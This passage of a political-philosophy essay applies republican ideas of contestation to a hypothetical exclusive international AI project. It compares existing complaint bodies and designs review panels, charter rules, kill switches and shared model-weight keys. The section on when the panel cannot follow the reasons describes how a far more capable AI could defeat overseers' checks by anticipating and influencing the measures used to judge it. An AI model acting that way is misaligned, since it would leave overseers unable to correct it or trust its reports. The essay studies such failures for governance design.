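The Panel can only recommend whether to investigate, and the Bank's Board, whose directors represent the member governments, has to approve. In April 2026, for example, the Board approved recommendations to investigate a cyclone recovery project in Mozambique and not to investigate an emissions project in Indonesia, according to the Inspection Panel. If the Board approves an investigation, the Panel can examine the Bank's files, interview staff and visit the site, and its findings become public. It considers only whether the Bank followed its own policies. It does not judge the borrowing government, and complainants cannot use it to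 argue that the policies themselves are unfair.

If the Panel finds a violation, it cannot stop the project or order compensation. The Bank's management, whose conduct the Panel has criticised, draws up an action plan for the Board to approve. Management has reported on these plans twice a year since 2016, most recently in the World Bank's *Overview of Status of Implementation of Ongoing Management Action Plans* (2025). The Panel publishes the reports, so complainants can at least find out what management says it has done. Since 2020 the Bank has also had a separate Dispute Resolution Service, through which complainants and the borrower can try to reach an agreement.

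Some complaints have nevertheless preceded large changes. The first concerned the Arun III dam in Nepal, and the Bank withdrew from the project in 1995. In 2024 it suspended payments for a conservation and tourism project in Tanzania while the Panel was investigating reports of violence and evictions around Ruaha National Park, and the project ended later that year. It is hard to know how much the Panel contributed to these outcomes. The Bank also had financial doubts about Arun III, and in both cases campaigners were pressing it in other ways.

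Complainants also had influence only over projects that the Bank funded. In 2000, after a critical Panel report on a plan to resettle poor farmers in a traditionally Tibetan part of Qinghai province, China withdrew its loan request and said it would pay for the scheme itself. The complaint had ended the Bank's involvement but not necessarily the resettlement.

The Bank can also reorganise the system that investigates it. In March 2026 a task force published a draft report on integrating the complaint bodies across the World Bank Group. This may make complaining simpler, but the Bank will decide, and the people who use the Panel can only comment.

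### What went with changed decisions

| Body | Who can bring a challenge | What they can see | Who decides | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist list, since 2011 | Listed people and organisations | A summary of reasons, then a redacted report | The committee, but a recommendation to remove stands unless all members reject it or the Council intervenes | Removal from the list |
| FATF grey list | No independent appeal; governments can comment and negotiate | Public standards, findings and remaining steps | The FATF's members | Removal, usually after reforms |
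| Inspection Panel | People whom a Bank project may have harmed | Published findings and action plan | The Bank's Board | An action plan; occasionally the end of the Bank's support |

Of the three, only the Ombudsperson procedure lets an outsider bring about a change that most of the deciding group may oppose. Disclosure does not explain this difference, because a grey-listed government can read far more of the case against it than Kadi could but has less chance of overturning the decision. Independence does not explain it either, because the Panel's members have more secure positions than the Ombudsperson.

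A more likely explanation is that the bodies differ in what happens when those in power do nothing. Once the Ombudsperson has recommended removal, the sanctions end if no one acts to keep them. But a grey-listed country stays on the list until the FATF's members agree to remove it, and a critical Panel report changes nothing at the Bank until management and the Board act on it.

The three bodies differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove this. Taking one person off a list of suspected terrorists requires little sacrifice from fifteen governments, especially if that person is no longer dangerous. Cancelling a loan can cost hundreds of millions of dollars and offend the borrower. Since nobody has ever overridden the Ombudsperson, it is unclear whether the rule restrains the members or they simply find the reports convincing. A case in which a permanent member badly wanted to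 keep someone on the list would be a better test.

The Council's other sanctions lists allow a closer comparison, because the same fifteen governments run them without an Ombudsperson. The comparison is still imperfect, because a name on a civil-war list may be used as leverage in peace talks. The Council limited the Ombudsperson to the terrorist list partly to avoid such complications.

A group of governments that now includes Switzerland, Germany and Costa Rica had campaigned for fairer sanctions since 2005, but the Council created a strong procedure, the Ombudsperson, only after a court it did not control had threatened to stop Europe from carrying out the Council's decisions. The FATF and the World Bank have not faced a comparable threat. If the threat was decisive, a right of challenge may be easiest to win while the body still needs cooperation that others can refuse.

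The Ombudsperson and the Panel serve individuals and communities, so they are weak evidence about what excluded states could achieve. The FATF deals with states but offers them no independent review. States have fared slightly better in the courts that Kadi used. In 2021 the Court of Justice ruled that Venezuela could challenge EU sanctions that restricted exports to it, although Venezuela lost the case two years later. If Germany and the Netherlands, two of Forethought's nine founders, enforced the project's embargo through an EU regulation, Kenya could presumably ask the same courts to annul the regulation, but the courts could not order the United States to sell Kenya chips.

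## Which rights of contestation would answer the objection?

A contestation right is an outsider's enforceable right to challenge a group's decision and have it reviewed. Few international bodies grant one that can overturn their members' decisions. A republican needs a standard for judging which rights would be enough against an exclusive AI body, and Pettit has one for the relationship between citizens and their state.

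On his account, citizens need two kinds of control. They control who governs, through elections and public scrutiny of appointments, and they contest what those people do, in the courts, the media or the streets. Elections alone would leave some citizens unprotected, because a government can keep its majority for decades while neglecting the same minority. Contestation lets a person object to a decision without first persuading a majority.

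Pettit judges the whole system by a "tough-luck test". Suppose a government decides to build a prison next to someone's home. The system passes if the neighbour, though unhappy, has good reason to blame bad luck and not officials' hostility or indifference. It can pass even if an official dislikes the neighbour, as long as the system, working properly, would have chosen the same site anyway. It can also pass if the neighbour wrongly suspects a grudge or keeps campaigning against the prison.

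Pettit stipulates that the test is only for people who share equally in an adequate system of control. Without that condition, a society that chose its slaves by a fair lottery would seem to pass, because each slave could put his position down to bad luck. Republicans can answer that a slave has no share of control once the lottery is over. Losers must therefore keep their share of control after they lose. If a country forfeited its right of challenge along with its good standing, it would lose the right when it most needed it.

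Countries outside an AI body cannot vote the founders out, so contestation has to protect them more than it protects citizens. A country that the body turned down would need good reason to believe that any other country with the same plan would have got the same answer. It would also need to have had a fair chance to shape the rules that the body applied. The first condition guards against what Pettit calls a state's discriminatory power, its power to treat like cases differently. The usual protection against that power is the rule of law, with independent judges. The second condition guards against discretionary power, the power to choose which uniform rules to impose, which judges cannot remove if they only apply the rules.

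### A refused training run

Suppose it is 2032, and Forethought's project has lowered its training limit to 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Kenya never joined the project but is in good standing. Its health ministry wants to use 10²⁵ FLOP to train a medical model in Swahili and several other languages, on 2,000 H100 chips that it bought before the treaty. The ministry applies for permission and offers to admit inspectors. The United States, which can decide such questions alone, votes no, and the board tells Kenya only that the model would be unsafe.

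The evidence is a message an American intelligence agency intercepted. In it, a Kenyan engineer wrote that the model would help improve its own training. The agency thinks this means automating AI research, the ability the project's oversight is supposed to prevent. The engineer was actually describing a program that removes duplicate patient records. Nobody on the board knows this, and Kenya cannot explain it because it has never heard of the message.

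Even if everyone on the board is acting in good faith, only the board can correct its mistakes, and it has no particular reason to look for them.

### Notice and reasons

With a right to notice and information, Kenya could read the training limit and the conditions for permission before it applied. The board would also have to tell Kenya which condition it had failed and how long it had to respond. The board could then no longer surprise countries, for example by lowering the limit during a training run and declaring them in breach. Kenya would learn that the board suspected it of automating AI research, but not why, and the board could still refuse any applicant at will.

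A right to reasons would require the board to connect the facts to a published rule. The board would then find it harder to refuse Kenya because its president had criticised the project, or because an American company hoped to sell the country a medical model. However, the board could still give a false reason, or an honest but mistaken one.

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, recommends short letters in plain language when a decision by an AI system has serious consequences. He cites Tom Tyler's finding that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when the authorities explain them intelligibly. Abiri uses "legitimacy" in the sociological sense of a widespread belief, among those under a power, that its exercise is rightful. This is worth having because people who hold the belief tend to cooperate. But republicans value reasons mostly because somebody else can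 test them, so they should be a little wary of a well-written letter that might reconcile Kenyans to a decision they had no power to change.

### Standing, review and reversal

Standing is the right to bring a complaint. Without it, Kenya would have to find a founder willing to bring the complaint, and that founder could drop it in exchange for something else. Individuals and organisations should have standing too, including the engineer and the hospitals that hoped to use the model. For people whose government does not represent them, this may be the only way to be heard. Standing removes the founders' control over which complaints are brought, but it is of limited use if the board itself hears them.

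The reviewers therefore have to come from elsewhere. On a panel of seven, the founders might choose three members, representative states outside the project might choose another three, and those six might choose the chair. Members would serve one fixed term, and the panel's budget would come from a fund that the board could not cut. Choosing some of the reviewers would also give outsiders a little of the control over appointments that citizens have in a democracy.

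Some technical expertise already exists outside the companies. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty under which an international network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits of models, information security and governance, and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Such institutes could advise the panel but should not choose its members. Governments launched a network of this kind in 2024. Six of its ten members were on Forethought's list of founders, and Kenya was also a member.

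The panel should not leave everything to experts. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* recalls the negotiations over a nuclear test ban, when seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The governments' dispute over the number of inspections was really about how much doubt each would accept, which no instrument could settle. Likewise, an expert might estimate a 3 percent chance that Kenya's model could automate AI research, but could not say whether 3 percent was too much. The charter could let the board refuse a run even on a small chance of disaster, as long as the board applied the same limit to everyone, which the panel could check.

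Review achieves much less if the panel can only advise. National parliaments in the European Union can object that a proposed law deals with something better left to member states. If a third of their votes support the objection within eight weeks, they trigger a "yellow card", and the European Commission must reconsider the proposal, though it can still go ahead. Rost describes the most important use of this procedure, in 2012, when twelve parliaments objected to a regulation on the right to strike and other collective action. The Commission did not accept the objection. It withdrew the proposal, but said this was because it lacked support among governments.

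A right to have decisions suspended or reversed would let the panel cancel the refusal. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, hold that limits on frontier AI can be designed so that outsiders can verify and independently audit them. If so, the panel could allow the run on condition that inspectors test the model every two weeks for signs that it is learning to do AI research.

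Suspension is most useful against penalties. If the board accused Kenya of having already started, the panel could suspend the embargo while it heard the case but keep the chips switched off. The world would be no less safe, and Kenyan firms would not go bankrupt over an accusation that might be false.

By this point the board would have lost most of its power to discriminate. But the founders hold just over two thirds of the equity, so they could still respond to a defeat by changing the rules, perhaps by banning medical models outright or abolishing the panel.

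### Amending the charter and letting it expire

To prevent this, the charter could require outsiders' consent to amendments that affect them. It might require a majority of the representative states outside the project, in addition to the founders' two thirds. Giving every country a veto would be worse, because any one of them could block an amendment until the rest met its demands. The consent requirement should apply to the training limit, the conditions for good standing, the penalties and the panel itself. Since new algorithms might make a lower training limit urgent, the board could lower it for ninety days, after which the old limit would return unless outsiders had agreed to the change.

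A veto on amendments protects outsiders only from changes for the worse. If the original charter is unfair, the founders can refuse to amend it. With an expiry date, the founders instead lose their powers if nobody acts. Rost includes compulsory periodic reauthorisation among the minimum conditions for giving a superintelligence a limited role in government, and the same condition makes sense for a body that is building one. But outsiders would have to agree to each renewal, so that the founders could not reauthorise themselves.

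This would give outsiders real bargaining power. Only the founders' special powers should end at the deadline, including their exemption from the training limit, their control over who may buy chips, and the embargo. The limits on dangerous training should continue, and should then bind the founders too. If outsiders refused to renew the arrangement, the founders would have to stop training at the frontier until the parties agreed on something new. The founders would strongly dislike this, and many would refuse to join a project on those terms. A longer period between renewals would make the condition easier to accept, but would also leave outsiders without this leverage for longer.

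### Kenya's case under four arrangements

| Arrangement | What Kenya can do | What happens to the refusal | What the founders can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rights | Ask the board to think again | It stands unless the board changes its mind | Refuse any run for any reason |
| Consultation | See a summary of the concern and reply to it | The board may withdraw it | Listen to Kenya and refuse anyway |
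| Binding review | Have the evidence tested before an independent panel | The panel cancels it | Change the rules or abolish the panel |
| Binding review and a say over the charter | The same, and vote with other outsiders on changes to the rules | The panel cancels it | Hold on to existing rules until they expire, or defy the panel |

Consultation might well get Kenya its permission. If the summary mentioned a program for improving training, the engineer could explain it in an afternoon, and a friendly board would be glad to have the mistake cleared up. But Kenya's success would then depend on the board's friendliness, because a board that was annoyed with Kenya could read the same explanation and refuse.

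The arrangements differ more clearly if Kenya deserves to lose. Suppose the engineer had planned to automate AI research, and the panel upholds the refusal. After binding review, Kenya has good reason to think that any other outsider would have lost too. It has no reason to think the founders would have lost, since they are training much larger models to do AI research. Even if the panel applies the rule perfectly, binding review still fails the tough-luck test, because Kenya's bad luck is that it isn't one of the nine founding countries.

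A say over the charter would partly fix this. Outsiders might accept the founders' exemption for a few years because somebody has to do the research, or because outsiders get a good share of the proceeds. If they had agreed to the exemption in a vote where they could have defeated it, and could later refuse to renew it, Kenya could regard its defeat as much closer to bad luck. Its share in the system would still be far from equal, since the United States would keep its 52 percent.

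### Secrets and delays

The founders will object that they cannot show Kenya an intercepted message without revealing how they intercepted it. The United Kingdom addressed this problem in its courts in 1997 by introducing special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who may examine secret evidence on behalf of someone who may not. They are seriously handicapped because they normally cannot discuss the case with that person after seeing the evidence. An advocate who read the engineer's message might not realise that it was about duplicate records, and could not ask.

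The European Court of Human Rights held in 2009 that detained terrorism suspects must be told enough about the allegations to instruct their advocate effectively. An AI panel could adopt the same rule. Kenya would learn that the concern was about software for improving the training process, but not who had said so or how the agency knew. If even this would expose a source, the board would have to either accept the exposure or withdraw the refusal. That would sometimes be painful, but without this requirement a government could win any case by calling its evidence secret.

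The founders also should not decide who gets clearance, because they could exclude every lawyer who had beaten them. The panel could keep a list of advocates whom a founder and an outside government had both approved before any dispute arose. Some risk of leaks would remain, but this sort of case does not require anyone to see the project's own model weights, its most dangerous secret. Kenya has secrets to protect as well. The ministry's data centre would be full of medical records, and War on the Rocks notes that inspections have always created opportunities for espionage.

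Delay is a fairly small problem. Kenya's run would take five months, so a hearing within a week and a ruling within thirty days would reduce safety only slightly, as long as the chips stayed off in the meantime. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour, leaving 2,000 chips idle for thirty days would cost about $2.9 million. Whenever the project lost, it could pay Kenya this amount, which would give it a reason to check its evidence before refusing.

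Challenges to the project's own actions are harder to handle. For example, outsiders might object to the release of a model when a rival is only weeks behind. In the most urgent cases, the project may have to act first and face review within days. However, Forethought wants the project to have a large enough lead to pause for safety, and a lead that allows a pause of months would usually leave time for a week-long hearing.

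### Obstruction, and who checks the panel

If all 184 countries outside the founding group could bring cases, some would do so just to be a nuisance. Existing complaint procedures have attracted few cases, but governments may bring more when an industry is at stake. The panel could dismiss weak complaints on written submissions alone, charge costs for frivolous ones, and hear similar cases together. The rule that chips stay off during a hearing also helps, because a government that wants to train a model gains nothing by prolonging its own case.

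A more serious worry is that the panel might become a new master. Seven people who could decide which AI models may be built would have a lot of power over the world. Critics of powerful courts have long made a similar complaint. Hickey's *Legitimacy not Justice* quotes the legal philosopher John Finnis, who sees a "drift everywhere towards the subjection of legislative to judicial power", and considers whether republican ideas can nevertheless justify judicial review.

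This panel would have less power than that. It could cancel a refusal or a penalty, or attach conditions to a run, but it could not set the training limit, start a case on its own or impose an embargo. It would have to publish its reasons, with secret passages removed. The board could return to the panel with new evidence. Founders and outsiders acting together could dismiss a panel member for misconduct or change the rule the panel had applied. The panel's most dangerous mistake would be to allow a run that led to a disaster, which is a good reason to let the board refuse a run even when the probability of harm is small.

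Someone can always ask who checks the last checker. For the state, Pettit gives the old republican answer of a mixed constitution, in which several centres of power check one another and none has the final check. Simpson worries that the checkers might together become the new master. That worry applies here too, but the board, the panel and the outside governments would have such different interests that they would seldom combine against Kenya.

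### Editing rules that others wrote

In earlier essays, Pettit likened voters to authors and people who contest decisions to editors. One could object that outsiders with contestation rights would only edit what the founders had written. They might win every case about the training limit without ever discussing whether nine countries should be building superintelligence.

Dzoba's *Guarding Against Imperium* makes a version of this complaint about Pettit's theory of the state. Pettit defines control as requiring people both to influence a process and to give it a direction they want. Dzoba argues that Pettit's model leaves ordinary citizens badly equipped to provide that direction, because elected legislators have a kind of influence that citizens lack. He would give citizens resources for checking officials and affecting legislation directly. The gap between a Kenyan nurse and the project's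 board would be much wider than the gap between citizens and their legislators.

Abiri finds the same limit in Meta's Oversight Board, the court-like body the company set up to review its decisions about what users may post. He thinks such procedures can make decisions less arbitrary and force a company to explain its reasoning in public. They can justify how Meta moderates speech, but not how much power it has over speech. He therefore wants rules about AI to be made in institutions that a political community already accepts as its own. This is sensible advice for a country with a parliament, but there is no world parliament, and an AI project cannot wait for one to be created.

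One substitute might be a citizens' assembly. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026) proposes one that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of governments and AI companies. An assembly of 1,000 people drawn by lot from the whole world would have about 93 members from Forethought's nine founding countries and about seven from Kenya. The assembly could draft the charter, or propose amendments that the founders and outside states would have to vote on.

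Republicans have mixed views on choosing assembly members by lot. Dzoba reports that Pettit prefers elected assemblies, partly because he thinks randomly chosen ones are prone to a kind of domination that elected ones avoid. Kenyans could not dismiss any of the assembly's 1,000 members, including the seven Kenyans. This matters less if the assembly only makes proposals and others decide.

Challenges can also lead to better rules, and Abiri recommends remedies that correct the rule as well as the outcome. If the panel cancelled five refusals for the same fault, it could oblige the board to reconsider the rule within six months and put outsiders' amendments to a vote. Outsiders would then begin to write some of the text, though the founders would have chosen the subject.

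In *Antipower, Agency, and the Republican Case for Global Institutional Pluralism*, Macdonald says that what is at stake is whether people participate in a powerful group or are merely subject to it. She thinks republican institutions should let people deal with such groups as insiders as far as possible. By this standard, a Kenyan who can bring a case is still an outsider, though a well-protected one. Kenya would begin to be an insider when it voted on the charter.

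### When the panel cannot follow the reasons

All of this assumes the panel can understand why the board refused. By 2032, the board might rely on an AI system that had analyzed every message, paper and purchase order from Kenya and produced ten thousand pages of reasons for classifying the run as dangerous.

In Rost's account, an accountable body must be open about what it does, justify it to somebody, and face consequences if it does badly. For a central bank, these requirements work as separate checks. A bank may be secretive and still have to answer to legislators, who can replace its governor. Suppose that each check misses one abuse in five. If the checks fail independently, only 0.8 percent of abuses will get past all three (0.2³). Rost argues that they stop being independent when the governing agent is far more capable than its overseers, because all three rely on the overseers' ability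 to judge its performance. If one overseer's confusion defeats every check at once, 20 percent of abuses will get past all three, the same as with a single check.

Rights to notice, reasons and review could all formally exist and still fail because nobody on the panel understood the case file. Adding more rights would not solve this problem.

Security-cleared advocates can help if the file is hard to understand because its reasoning is secret, but not if no human could follow that reasoning even with full access. Rost discusses a 2016 case involving secrecy, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a program called COMPAS to assess offenders, with warnings about its limits, although its maker kept the method secret. COMPAS is a fairly simple statistical model, so an expert with access could have understood it.

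The panel could use AI systems of its own, but if only the project had the best ones, the panel would have to check the project with the project's own systems or with worse ones. It could also check how often the system's past warnings had proved correct. Rost doubts that this would work for long, because a superintelligence could anticipate and influence the measures people used to judge it.

The charter might instead say that a refusal lapses after a fixed time unless the board can defend it with reasons the panel can check. Some correct warnings, perhaps including an important one, would fail this requirement. Before the deadline, though, inspectors could test smaller versions of the model and look for evidence that people could understand. Without some such rule, Kenya would have a right to a hearing, but nobody could tell whether it had won the argument.

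### Enforcing a ruling

The United States could ignore a panel ruling in Kenya's favor, and the record of international courts is not encouraging. In 2004, the International Court of Justice ordered the United States to review the convictions of 51 Mexicans whom the police had not told of their right to consular help. The US Supreme Court held in 2008 that American courts could not enforce the judgment without an act of Congress, and Texas executed one of the men that August. An AI treaty would therefore need national laws that made the panel's rulings binding in each founder's own courts. Congress could still repeal such a law, but it would have to do so in public.

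Small countries can seldom enforce a ruling by retaliating. Antigua and Barbuda won a case at the World Trade Organization against American restrictions on online gambling. When the United States did not comply, the organisation allowed Antigua to disregard American intellectual property rights worth up to $21 million a year. This was too little to change American policy, and years later Antigua was still asking for a settlement. The United States also blocked appointments to the organisation's Appellate Body, which by December 2019 had too few members to hear a case. It should be harder to leave an AI panel without enough members. Its members could stay in office until they were replaced, and an outside authority could choose the reviewers for a side that refused to.

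Rulings are easiest to enforce when they release people from a duty. The embargo on Kenya would work only if customs officers, banks and chip dealers in many countries took part. The treaty could release every country from applying a penalty that the panel cancels. Singapore could then sell Kenya what it liked without Washington's permission. This remedy would not help with goods that only the founders can supply, such as access to the project's own models. The United States could also threaten Singapore separately.

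For this reason outsiders need power of their own as well as rights. Macdonald revives "antipower", a term from an early essay by Pettit, to describe collective action that counteracts the power of a strong group. She argues that institutions cannot create all of it, because it also depends on material and cultural conditions. Forethought lists some threats other democracies could make to get the United States to accept an international project, such as closing their markets to American AI or forbidding their citizens to work on it. Outsiders could agree in advance to take these measures if a founder defied the panel. The threats would weaken as the project's AI replaced foreign engineers and made foreign customers less important.

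### Sharing the kill switches and the weights

The founders would have a stronger way to restrain one another, through their kill switches and their pieces of the encrypted model weights. Outsiders might ask for a share in both.

Giving every government its own switch would be reckless. If each holder had a 1 percent chance a year of using a switch wrongly, the chance that at least one of nine would do so is about 9 percent. With all 193 UN members, it rises to 86 percent. The project could instead give outsiders a single switch that worked only if three of five chosen holders agreed. If each had the same 1 percent chance of misusing it and they acted independently, the annual chance that three or more would do so is about one in 100,000. The real risk would be higher, because a hacker who could deceive one holder might deceive three. If each holder were 80 percent likely to act when there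 was a good reason, the switch would work in 94 percent of those cases.

Such a switch would not help Kenya with its medical model. Nobody would shut down the world's most important data centres over one licence, especially if Kenyan hospitals were using them by then. But the switch might deter something much worse, such as an attempt by the founders to seize other countries' territory.

Sharing control of the weights could improve security. Under the original plan, six of the nine founders would have to combine their pieces to decrypt the model. Suppose three outsiders also received pieces, and the project raised the requirement to ten of twelve. The nine founders could no longer decrypt the model without at least one outsider. A thief would need ten pieces instead of six, and even if all three outsiders leaked theirs, the thief would need seven from the founders. A piece would be useless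 by itself, so the outsiders could not run the model.

The drawback is that any three holders could keep the model locked, whereas the original plan would take four. A hostile government that bribed three of them could stop the project from using its model in an emergency. The outsiders would also have power only when somebody needed to decrypt the weights. A running model's weights are already in usable form inside the data centre, so if soldiers took over a building in Texas while the model was running there, withholding the piece in Nairobi would not stop them from using it.
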